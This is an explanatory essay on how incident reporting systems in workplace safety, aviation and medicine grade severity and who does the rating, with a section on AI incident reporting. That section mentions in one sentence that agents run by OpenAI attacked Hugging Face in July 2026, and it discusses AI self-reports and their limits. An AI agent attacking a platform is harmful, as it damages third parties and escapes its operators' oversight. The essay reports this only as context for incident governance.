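# How incident reporting systems classify severity, and who should rate the harm when AI is involved

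## What a severity rating is and who can give one

An incident reporting system is a set of rules, forms and records through which people who do hazardous work tell an authority, or one another, what has gone wrong. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had such systems for decades, and legislators have recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). No authority can examine every report equally closely, so the people who run these systems sort events by severity, which is how serious the harm was or could have been. An event's severity level often determines whether anyone outside the organisation hears of it and whether an investigation follows. The rater is the person, public body or computer program that assigns the level.

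An incident's severity rating depends heavily on choices that the designers of a reporting system make before the first report comes in. For example, suppose a crane on a building site drops a two-tonne bundle of steel from twenty metres. The bundle lands on open ground where nobody happens to be standing, and the only damage is some bent steel.

### Actual harm, potential harm and likelihood

This event rates very low on actual harm but about as high as a building-site accident can on potential harm, because the bundle would very probably have killed anyone beneath it. An event that did no harm but could have is called a near miss, and the designers of a reporting system have to decide whether to include near misses. This question is still open for AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions of an AI incident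 require actual harm, while some broader ones include potential harm.

Workplace safety law mostly covers both. Safe Work Australia's *Notifiable incidents, extended absences and suicides* (2025) is a handbook to Australia's model safety law, which binds employers only in the states and territories that adopt it. Under that law, an employer must notify the regulator of a "dangerous incident" even if it injured nobody. The handbook describes these as incidents where a person escaped death or serious injury "only by chance", such as a load dropping from a crane, from any height. An object falling into a clearly established exclusion zone doesn't count, because the precaution worked as intended. So when a crane drops a load onto empty ground, the employer need not notify the regulator if a fence kept people out, but probably must if the crew had merely gone to lunch.

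The fence changes the likelihood of harm but not its potential severity, because two tonnes of steel can still kill someone inside the fence. Safe Work Australia separates the two when it explains what makes a risk "serious": the incident could reasonably have caused death or serious injury, and there was a real rather than remote chance that it would. The rater therefore has to ask whether anyone was in the area or likely to be there.

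Some organisations rate consequence and likelihood on separate scales. The Canadian safety association WSPS grades consequences in five steps, up to a fatality or permanent disability, and likelihood in another five, the lowest of which means less than a 5% chance that the event occurs in the next year. The dropped steel scores the full five for potential consequence. Its likelihood is harder to rate, because the scale covers future events and this one has already happened. The remaining uncertainty is how easily somebody could have been underneath. If the rater then multiplies the two scores, as many safety managers do, a rare event that would kill (five times one) gets the same score as a constant event that hurts nobody (one times five), and a reader who sees only the product cannot tell them apart.

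A severity rating can also leave out likelihood. The Dropped Objects Calculator, featured in eLCOSH's *Chevron's Dropped Object Prevention Program*, uses a mathematical model to estimate potential harm to a person from the object's mass and the height of the fall. It gives this estimate whether or not anyone was present.

### One line or several levels

A reporting threshold determines which events must be reported to an authority. For cranes in Britain, *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* (2013) cover the collapse, overturning or failure of any load-bearing part of lifting equipment, "other than an accessory for lifting". *Dangerous occurrences*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists chains and slings among the accessories. If a load-bearing part of the crane broke, the employer must report the dropped steel. This provision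 does not apply if a sling snapped, even though the steel hit the ground just as hard, or if the driver released the load by mistake and nothing broke.

This is arbitrary in any single case, but the argument for it is that it speeds up reporting. HSE tells employers that reporting requires no complex analysis, only a reasonable judgement about whether there was a real risk of harm, so that reports come in quickly and information does not get lost. A site manager can find out within minutes whether a sling or the crane itself gave way, but could argue with an inspector for weeks about how likely it was that somebody would walk past.

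A graded scale has several levels in place of one line. For a training exercise on dropped objects, the American Wind Energy Association's *AWEA Safety Campaign Dropped Objects Impact Exercise* (2021) has four:

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| Slight | No injury, or one that may need only first aid |
| Minor | Medical treatment beyond first aid, but no days away from work and no restricted work or job transfer |
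| Major | A non-fatal injury that costs the worker time beyond the day or shift on which it happened |
| Fatality | Death from the injury |

The dropped steel is at the bottom of this scale if rated by actual harm and at the top if rated by potential harm, so a record that gives one level without stating which kind of severity it measures is close to useless. A scale records more information than a threshold and lets an authority match its response to the level, but it also creates more boundaries for people to disagree or bargain over. Reporting systems often combine the two designs by having raters grade every event while the law makes everything above a certain grade reportable.

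### The possible raters

Somebody still has to choose the level. At least six people or groups could rate the dropped steel, and they differ in what they know and in what they could lose depending on the rating.

| Rater | What they know | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| The person involved (the crane driver) | What happened in the seconds before the drop, though perhaps not why a part broke | A high rating may bring blame or dismissal |
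| The person harmed (here, a worker who had just crossed the ground) | Where people really walked; after an injury, how bad it was and how long it lasted | A high rating may support a claim for compensation; speaking up may anger the employer |
| The employer or the crane's manufacturer | Maintenance records, design, schedules and staffing: usually more than anyone else | A high rating may raise insurance costs, lose contracts and help the other side in court |
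| The regulator | Similar events at many other sites, but this one mainly through the employer's account | A high rating brings work, and perhaps the charge that inspections were lax |
| An independent investigator | Whatever evidence the law or the employer opens up | Little from the rating itself, though a reputation and later commissions may depend on it |
| A program | Only the inputs that somebody enters, such as mass and height | Nothing of its own in the case of a calculator; its owner or buyer may have a great deal |

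The employer has the best information about an incident but often also the strongest reason to rate it low. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how accurately employers record injuries. According to Safety+Health's *The Government Accountability Office finds fear, intimidation may influence the accuracy*, the auditors heard that some employers leave injuries out for fear of higher compensation costs or of losing bids for work. Some workers also don't report injuries because they fear for their jobs or for bonuses tied to low injury rates. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners surveyed reported pressure, from employers or workers, to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would look less serious and not be recorded. *GAO pressure on occ health to underreport*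 reproduces one practitioner's account of a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until somebody certified that first aid was enough.

That manager was trying to influence whether the injury was recorded as "slight" or "minor" on the wind industry's scale, and the paperwork changed without any change in the injury. It is less clear how much such pressure distorts the totals. Nearly half of the practitioners thought it had a minor effect on the accuracy of the data, and 15% thought the effect was major.

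### Three parts of independence

The usual remedy is to have somebody independent give the rating, but independence can mean several things. Software engineers have had to define it precisely because critical projects use a second team to check the developers' work. The US National Academies describe that team's independence as freedom to operate without interference or restraint. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* follows the engineering body IEEE and divides independence into three kinds. Financial independence means that the checkers' budget is held outside the development organisation. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the checking and decides what to examine, how and when. Technical independence means that the checkers rely on their own expertise to assess the product.

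The parts about money and organisation apply to incidents unchanged. In the third part, access to evidence replaces expertise, because expertise is of little use to an investigator who cannot examine the crane, read the maintenance log or interview the driver. An independent assessment is therefore a rating or investigation by someone who has no stake in the result and has their own access to the evidence.

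In practice, a rater may have some of these parts without the others. A consultant hired by the building firm may inspect the whole crane and read every log, but the firm pays the bill and may hope for a mild report. A government inspector owes the firm nothing, but may know only what the firm wrote on a form. "Independent" describes neither of them well. NASA's arrangement is mixed, since a central directorate funds its checking programme but projects may also pay for services directly.

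### How far raters agree

If a severity level describes the event and not the rater, then two people who rate the same event separately ought to arrive at the same level. Inter-rater agreement is the measure of how often they do. The plain percentage flatters them, because even people who guess will sometimes match. Statisticians therefore usually report kappa, which takes out the agreement that one would expect by chance:

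kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two inspectors read the same hundred reports of dropped loads, rate the potential harm in each as "serious" or "not serious", and agree on seventy. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* illustrates chance agreement with two observers who each toss a fair coin for every case. Both would land on "serious" a quarter of the time and both on "not serious" another quarter, so they would agree on 50% of cases by chance. Using that figure, the inspectors' kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, which means they achieved two fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance (*Measuring agreement among several raters*).

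No mathematical rule determines whether a kappa of 0.4 is good enough. Researchers often use labels from the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons classify broken shoulders, uses these labels but describes them as arbitrary. The coin example is also a simplification. When nearly all events are minor, two raters who write "not serious" out of habit will agree most of the time by chance, so the same 70% agreement would give a much lower kappa. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two managers with the same bonus at stake may agree perfectly on levels that are all too low.

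### Why counts of incidents mislead

The events discussed so far were all reported, but many never are. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had recorded harm to Medicare patients that the office had identified in an earlier study. About half of the events were missing. In many cases staff had not thought of the event as harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. In effect, staff had already rated these events as not harmful, so nobody counted them. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than less severe ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

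Hospitals also fail to report some of the events they do capture to outside authorities. In a small sample, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found 15 captured events that hospitals were required to report, and the hospitals had reported five of them.

The share of harm that goes unreported changes over time, so a trend in reported events may not match the trend in harm. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) compares the inspector general's 2025 report, in which hospitals missed 49% of harm events, with an equivalent figure of 86% in 2012. At those rates, the same 100 events would have produced 14 hospital records at the earlier date and 51 at the later one, and someone reading only the records would conclude that harm had more than tripled. Yet the inspector general's studies, collected in HHS OIG's *Adverse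 Events*, found that 27% of patients were harmed in the first study and 25% in the later one. Part of the rise in recorded events may come from a broader test, since the later study also gave hospitals credit for surveillance other than incident reports. Such a change in method can also raise the count when harm has not increased.

Changes in the law also affect incident counts. In 2025, Australia's model law added duties to notify serious falls and incidents with mobile machinery. A state that adopts them should expect more notifications the next year, even if its building sites are no more dangerous than before. A low count can therefore mean that an industry is safe, that it underreports, or that the threshold for notification is high.

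### The same questions for AI

AI incident reporting has most of these difficulties and fewer institutions to deal with them. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification for AI incidents and no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. They also raise a counting problem that does not arise with cranes. If one model makes the same error in thousands of separate deployments, it is unclear whether to count one incident or thousands. Automatic detection does not remove the need for people to report incidents. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

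The hardest cases involve AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. These cases became pressing in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent's transcript is the stored record of its outputs and tool use. It sometimes includes the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts. An AI self-report is an AI system's account of its own actions or errors. Self-reports add the AI system as a seventh possible rater to the six around the crane, and this rater is both a program and the party involved.

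Outsiders rarely have the evidence needed to check such an account. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public incident databases depend on voluntary disclosure, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. They want the companies that develop and deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. Until a company does so, an outside rater has only the company's own account to work from.

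## How aviation grades occurrences and keeps investigators separate

Civil aviation comes closer than most industries to giving outside raters their own evidence. After a crash, the state where it happened must secure the wreckage and preserve any evidence that might be lost, and its investigators can read the flight recorders themselves instead of relying on the airline's account.

The industry also grades events in two ways. Investigators sort them into accidents, serious incidents and incidents, largely according to what happened to the people and the aircraft. European airlines and authorities give each event a risk score that deliberately excludes the outcome. Investigators class a near collision between two full airliners below a broken ankle, but the near collision can get a far higher risk score.

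### Accident, serious incident and incident

The three classes come from ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. For an aircraft with people on board, an accident has to happen between the moment anyone boards intending to fly and the moment the last of them gets off. It must also have at least one of these results:

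- Someone dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it (including a part that has come off), or from direct exposure to jet blast.
- The aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength, performance or handling and would normally require a major repair or a replacement part.
- The aircraft is missing, or nobody can get to it.

An injury is serious if it puts a person in hospital for more than 48 hours, with the stay starting within seven days of the injury. Any broken bone also counts, except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose. So do injuries to internal organs, second- or third-degree burns, any burns over more than 5% of the body, cuts that cause severe bleeding or damage nerves, muscles or tendons, and verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation. Injuries from natural causes and injuries that people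 inflict on themselves or each other do not count. For its statistics, ICAO treats an injury as fatal if the person dies within thirty days.

The damage test has similar exceptions. Damage confined to a single engine does not make an event an accident, and neither do burst tyres, small dents in the skin or minor damage from hail or birds. An investigator can settle most of these points with a hospital record or a repair estimate.

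An incident is any occurrence, other than an accident, in the operation of an aircraft that affects safety or could affect it. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". ICAO notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". If a controller's mistake causes two airliners to converge, investigators could learn the same things from it whether the aircraft collide or miss by thirty metres. Since ICAO makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation, there is little reason to study only accidents. Even so, ICAO's council did not adopt rules on notifying and investigating serious incidents until 1994, although the annex dates from 1951.

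The class is therefore a poor guide to how many people could have died. A flight attendant breaking an ankle in turbulence counts as an accident, while a near-collision between two airliners with 300 people on board counts as at most a serious incident.

Deciding whether an incident had a "high probability" of becoming an accident takes judgement. Hong Kong's accident investigators, the AAIA, do it in two steps. They first consider whether there is a credible scenario in which the incident could have escalated into an accident. If there is, they look only at the defences that had not failed, such as the crew's training, air traffic control and warning systems. If an accident would have required several of these to fail at once, they classify the event as an incident. If few or none were left, or only luck prevented an accident, they classify it as a serious incident.

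ICAO also publishes a list of typical serious incidents, and national versions of it differ. The British Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) lists any case in which a member of the flight crew becomes incapacitated in flight. When there are two pilots, Hong Kong's list includes such a case only if the extra workload for the remaining crew compromised safety. If a pilot faints beside a healthy colleague during a quiet part of the flight, the event could therefore count as a serious incident in Britain but not in Hong Kong.

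The state that conducts the investigation reports the class to ICAO, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA). ICAO normally takes part in an investigation only if the responsible state asks it to, as ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. A national body therefore makes the final rating, and its independence is important.

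### A score that ignores the outcome

Few events reach investigators, but airlines, airports and air traffic services report many smaller ones, and their regulators need a way to decide which to look at first. Counting broken rules is not enough. Controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and when two aircraft come closer than that, it is called a loss of separation. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic services, points out that some losses of separation carry fairly little risk and that some encounters that comply with the rules could still have ended badly.

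European authorities grade occurrences with a common method, the European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). The rater assigns a letter for the worst likely accident the event could have led to and a digit from 0 to 9 for how close the event came to that accident.

Suppose two airliners with 180 seats each are flying near a busy airport. A controller clears one to climb through the other's altitude, and neither the controller nor the crews notice the conflict. Both aircraft carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Both crews comply, and the aircraft pass closer than the rules allow, but nobody is hurt.

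To find the letter, the rater chooses the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, which includes runway collisions, fires and collisions with terrain. Here it is an airborne collision. The rater then estimates how many people could have died. One aircraft with room for more than 100 passengers is enough for the top category, so this event gets an X. A cargo aircraft of equivalent size also gets an X, even with only its crew on board. The lower categories are S, M, I, E and A, in descending order. E is for an accident with no deaths or life-changing injuries, and A is for no likelihood of an accident.

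To find the digit, the rater goes through eight safety barriers in a fixed order and identifies the one that stopped the event from becoming an accident. The rater gives full weight to that barrier and to every later one that would still have been available. Earlier barriers get zero because the event had already got past them.

| Barrier | Weight | In the example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Comes before the barrier that worked | 0 |
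| 2. Tactical planning | 2 | Comes before the barrier that worked | 0 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | Comes before the barrier that worked | 0 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | Failed: nobody noticed the conflict | 0 |
| 5. Warning systems and the response to them | 3 | Stopped the event: both crews followed TCAS | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain: the crews might have seen each other | 1 |
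| 7. Protections | 1 | Assumed to have failed: little would soften a mid-air collision | 0 |
| 8. Low-energy occurrence | 1 | Not applicable to airborne collisions | 0 |

The total is 4. The scheme halves the total and rounds up to get the final digit, so the event scores X2. This score falls in the red band, which is for the highest risks. Yellow is for elevated risk and green for low risk.

Each score also has a numerical value, so that analysts can add up the values of many events. The value rises tenfold with each step towards the accident. The rows in the table below involve the same two airliners and the same assumptions about the later barriers, and differ only in what saved the aircraft.

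| What prevented the collision | Points | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller noticed and turned one aircraft in time | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | X3, yellow | 1,000 |
| The crews followed TCAS | 3 + 1 = 4 | X2, red | 10,000 |
| The crews saw each other and swerved | 1 | X1, red | 100,000 |
| Nothing; the aircraft collided | 0 | X0, red | 1,000,000 |

The flight attendant's broken ankle would probably score E0, if the rater thinks nobody could have died. The 0 means that the worst likely accident did happen, and the E means that it was minor. E0 has a value of 1,000, a tenth of the near collision's. Annex 13 ranks the two the other way round, classing the broken ankle as an accident and the near collision as only a serious incident.

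The scheme also avoids the ambiguity of a single multiplied score. X3 and E0 have the same numerical value, but the letter and digit show that E0 was a minor accident and X3 was a possible catastrophe that several barriers prevented. An analyst who adds up the values and reports only the total loses that distinction.

### How much the rater can change

The result depends on judgements about things that did not happen, even though the arithmetic looks exact. The seventh barrier, "Protections", includes luck, which the regulation calls "providence". In the TCAS example, a rater who decides that luck would still have kept the airliners apart adds one point, for a total of 5. That point changes the score from X2 to X3, the colour from red to yellow, and the value from 10,000 to 1,000.

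The rater does not need evidence that a later barrier would have worked, because a barrier scores the same whether the rater knows or assumes that it remained. The rater may also assume, with little or no information, that a barrier failed, and it then scores nothing. Two raters can therefore follow the rules correctly and give the same incomplete report different colours. The later barriers carry only small weights for a mid-air conflict, but a single point is sometimes enough to change the colour.

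The word "severity" can also mislead anyone comparing ratings, because in another widely used method, the Risk Analysis Tool, it means how close an event came to an accident, while in the European score it means how many people the accident might have killed. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, developed the tool for events in air traffic management. Under older guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, raters used it to judge losses of separation on the risk of collision and on controllability, roughly how well people had the situation under control. Because the tool's "severity" score reflects closeness to an accident, authorities converting it under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) use it for the probability half of the European score. They work out the letter separately, from the type of event and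 the mass of the aircraft.

### Who scores first and who decides

The organisation involved usually grades an occurrence first, and the authority makes the final decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) sets out the process. A pilot or controller who becomes aware of an event that may pose a significant risk must report it within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours after learning of the event to tell the national authority, or EASA if EASA certified the organisation.

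The organisation's stored report must include a risk classification. The authority reviews this classification, changes it if necessary and endorses it. Since January 2023 the authority has had to use the European scheme for this, and it converts the rating when an airline or air traffic service has used another method. The European Commission required every member state to report on 31 March 2026, and every five years after that, on its use of the scheme.

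After an occurrence is scored, the authority oversees the organisation's follow-up. If the organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary analysis and planned measures within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, its final results within three months. If the authority considers the measures inadequate, it must ensure that the organisation takes further action.

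This is a stronger check than an employer's own rating, but it is not a new investigation. An official who reads that the crews followed TCAS can correct the arithmetic, but may have no recording that shows whether they did. A loss of separation is still harder to play down than the crane driver's dropped load, because the pilots and the controller have separate duties to report and usually work for different organisations. An airline that plays down the event risks being contradicted by the air traffic service. If only one airline knows about an engineering fault, no other organisation can contradict its report.

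Investigators can also bypass the organisation's assessment. The European Union gives safety investigation authorities full access to their national database of reports, partly so they can decide for themselves which incidents to investigate.

### Why accident investigators do not work for the regulator

ICAO requires each state to have an accident investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere with an investigation. It adopted this standard only in 2016. States that cannot comply with a standard must notify ICAO.

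The United States separated the two jobs much earlier. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and runs most of the country's air traffic control. If the near collision described above happened over Chicago, the controller would probably be an FAA employee working under FAA procedures, and the FAA would have approved the aircraft and their warning systems. An FAA investigator might therefore have to conclude that colleagues had caused the event.

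Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate accidents, but at first placed it in the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In 1974 Congress passed a law making the board fully independent. It reasoned that the board would often have to criticise other government agencies and could not do so properly while it belonged to one. The NTSB investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot change a regulation or ground an aircraft, and the FAA may reject its advice. The board therefore never has to defend a rule it wrote, but it may be unable to fix a problem it finds.

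ICAO also bans using investigations to apportion blame or liability. This gives an airline mechanic, for example, more reason to talk openly, because the investigator is trying to prevent the next crash rather than prepare a case against the mechanic. Courts and regulators can still pursue blame or liability in separate proceedings.

Independent investigators still often need the manufacturer's engineers to interpret recorder data or explain how a part works, and they normally include them as advisers. The board decides what to examine and what to conclude, and it can test the manufacturer's explanation against the wreckage and the recordings. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses NTSB investigations and FAA rule-making as models for AI, but proposes a single government agency with power both to investigate AI companies and to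 require changes from them.

### Why confidential reports go to NASA

Recorders and wreckage are of little help with events that leave no trace, such as when a pilot misreads a chart and corrects the mistake before anyone notices. Only the pilot can report such a mistake. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

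NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they pass information on. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who filed them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still pursue a violation it learns of from another source, but it will generally waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. A pilot with a recent record of violations does not get the waiver.

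The European Union's regulation relies on legal protection instead of a separate agency, and a member state may let its civil aviation authority collect the reports. Organisations and authorities may use them only to maintain or improve safety, never to attribute blame or liability. Authorities must keep personal details out of the national database, and employers may not penalise staff for what they reported. Subject to its criminal law, a member state may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that it knows about only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation's term for this balance is "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience.

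The protection that encourages pilots to report also makes the reports useless for calculating how often something happens. Nobody knows what share of events pilots report to NASA, and that share can change, as it can with hospital reports. Pilots have more reason to file a report and secure the waiver when they fear that a controller saw their mistake than when they are sure nobody noticed. New air traffic control software that flagged every departure from an assigned altitude would therefore probably bring in more reports, even if pilots flew no worse. Two pilots may also report the same event.

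Dividing by the number of flights does not help, because the error is in the count of events. The reports can still show that a hazard exists and how it arises. For example, a dozen detailed accounts of the same confusing chart are a good reason to redraw it. If analysts have removed duplicates, the number of reports can also serve as a minimum for the number of events.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. Everyone on board both aircraft died. In each case a sensor had sent false readings to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which then repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

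The severity of this failure had been rated years before it happened. When a manufacturer seeks approval for an aircraft, it lists the ways each system could fail and grades the potential consequences, from least to most severe, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how much protection the system needs. For example, designers must not let a single failure lead to a catastrophic result.

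Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise what was happening, pull the nose back up, adjust the trim and, if necessary, switch off the motor that was moving the horizontal tail. If pilots always do this in time, the failure only adds to their workload. The rating therefore counted the pilots as a barrier, and it helped to justify a design in which MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. A rater using the European scheme makes the same kind of judgement when marking a barrier as "Remaining Assumed", but does so after the event, with at least a report to check it against.

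The NTSB examined this assumption in 2019, while assisting the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement of the tail without simulating the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, the fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed. The board recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure could produce. Indonesia's investigators listed Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors in the Lion Air crash.

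Investigators independent of Boeing and the FAA found the error, which is the purpose of the separation. But they had no part in the original rating, so they found it only after people had died. Boeing made that rating and the FAA reviewed it, but the FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own employees. An authority's power to change a company's rating is of little use if the authority accepts the company's assumptions.

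There was also a chance to investigate before the first crash. The previous day, another crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. That flight fits an entry in the published lists of typical serious incidents, which include system failures that "caused or could have caused difficulties controlling the aircraft". On the European scheme it would get the letter X, because an airliner with more than 100 seats could have gone out of control. If the rater gives two points for the crew's action, treats the misleading warnings as a failed barrier and gives one point for a late recovery, the result is X2, in the red band. But the crew's written report did not mention the shaking control column or the switches they had used, so the mechanics had incomplete information, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

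After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own analysts projected further fatal crashes over the life of the 737 MAX fleet if nobody changed the aircraft. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the tail motor, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. Safety again depended on pilots recognising the failure and responding in time. Boeing had not finished the software when the second aircraft crashed.

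## How medicine grades harm and how often raters disagree

Hospitals grade most events by what happened to the patient, so luck affects the rating far more than it does under Europe's aviation scheme. If a doctor writes "4U" for four units of insulin, a nurse may misread the U as a zero and inject forty. The patient's blood sugar may fall far enough to kill, or a large meal may offset most of the excess so that the patient never notices. A hospital would record these two outcomes several levels apart, even though the nurse made the same mistake in both cases and the same precaution, writing "units" in full, would help prevent it from happening again.

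### One insulin overdose on two scales

The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) sorts medication errors into nine categories, A to I. It defines harm as any impairment of the body's structure or of physical, emotional or psychological function, and any resulting pain.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, has a shorter scale for patient-safety events of all kinds. *AHRQ_PIF_7*, an entry in the LOINC code system for health records, reproduces its wording. The scale runs from death through severe, moderate and mild harm to no harm, and raters can also answer "unknown". Severe harm is an injury that "interferes significantly" with a person's functional ability or quality of life, and moderate harm affects these less than severe harm does. Mild harm means minimal symptoms or loss of function, or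 an injury whose only consequences are extra treatment, extra monitoring or a longer stay. "No harm" means the event reached the patient without evident injury.

The table rates nine versions of the insulin error on both scales.

| NCC MERP category | Definition, shortened | Version of the insulin error | AHRQ level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Doctors on the ward habitually write "U" for units | None: nothing reached the patient |
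| B | An error that did not reach the patient | A second nurse notices the forty units in the syringe | None: nothing reached the patient |
| C | Reached the patient without harm | The patient has just eaten and feels nothing | No harm |
| D | Needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | Staff discover the mistake, give sugar and test the patient's blood for hours; it stays normal | No harm |
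| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | The patient becomes shaky and confused, and recovers after an infusion of glucose | Mild |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital admission or a longer stay | The same, but the patient stays an extra night | Mild |
| G | Permanent harm | Very low blood sugar damages the patient's memory | Moderate or severe |
| H | Needed intervention to sustain life | The patient falls into a coma, needs a ventilator and recovers fully | Possibly mild |
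| I | Death | The patient dies | Death |

NCC MERP (2001) drew up a flow chart of yes-or-no questions to help raters find the right category. The questions include whether an actual error occurred, whether it reached the patient, whether it contributed to a death, and whether any harm was temporary. For the shaky patient who recovers after glucose, the answers lead to category E. A forgotten dose also counts as having reached the patient, so a nurse who gave no insulin could not put the event in category B.

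The scales differ most on the patient in a coma. NCC MERP puts this patient one step below death because staff had to intervene to keep the patient alive. AHRQ's levels describe the injury. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, a reporting form with similar wording, tells hospitals to judge harm after any attempts to limit it and to take the likely effects of treatment into account. If AHRQ's levels are read the same way, the harm is mild when the patient recovers fully, because the injury was limited to additional treatment. NCC MERP also ranks this patient's harm as more severe than that of the patient with lasting memory damage, and few patients would agree with that order.

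Using treatment as a measure of harm also means that the category partly reflects the hospital's habits. An extra night in hospital moves the insulin patient from E to F, and a cautious ward with empty beds is more likely to keep someone overnight than a crowded one.

NCC MERP also requires only that the error "may have contributed" to the harm. If a patient already dying of heart failure gets the forty units of insulin and dies that night, the event is Category I even if the insulin probably made little difference. AHRQ's definition of death doesn't mention cause and requires only that the patient was "dead at time of assessment".

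Potential harm has little effect on the rating on either scale. If one nurse stops a lethal dose of insulin and another stops a doubled vitamin pill, both errors are rated B, so a hospital can't use the category to decide which near misses to study first. The colours on NCC MERP's chart were also unhelpful for two decades. Death was green and category A was red until the council revised them in 2022.

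### Serious but not severe

Drug regulators mostly need a threshold, because they have to decide which cases a company must send them quickly. They set it by seriousness and use "severity" only for intensity, so what other industries call severity is closer to what drug regulators call seriousness. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the American edition of an international guideline for drug trials, warns that the two words are not synonyms. Under the guideline, an event is serious if it:

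- results in death;
- is life-threatening;
- requires a hospital admission or prolongs a stay;
- results in persistent or significant disability or incapacity; or
- is a birth defect.

A severe headache can meet none of these criteria, while a mild heart attack is serious because it puts the patient in hospital. When the insulin patient stays an extra night, the hospital's safety office could correctly record mild harm and a drug company could correctly class the same event as serious.

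A list of outcomes is useful because a company can check most of it against hospital records. A duty to report based on intensity would depend on how a patient described the pain and how a doctor wrote it down.

The guideline also rules out most speculation about what might have happened. "Life-threatening" means that the patient was at risk of death at the time, not that the event might have caused death if it had been more severe. Forty units of insulin that caused no symptoms would therefore not qualify, whereas aviation investigators class an incident as serious because it could easily have become an accident. The guideline does count some potential harm under "important medical events", which may jeopardise the patient or require treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. One example is a convulsion that does not lead to a hospital admission. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval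 safety data* (2025), which has applied to marketed drugs in the European Union since March 2026, makes these events a sixth item on the list. Deciding which events belong there takes medical judgement, so two careful companies are most likely to differ on this item.

A serious reaction in a trial is urgent only if it is also unexpected, meaning that its nature or severity does not match the company's own document on the drug. Intensity alone can therefore make a reaction unexpected. If the document lists hepatitis, the company must treat as unexpected the first case of fulminant hepatitis, which destroys the liver within days or weeks. The company has seven calendar days to notify regulators of an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and eight more to complete the report. It has fifteen days to report other serious, unexpected reactions.

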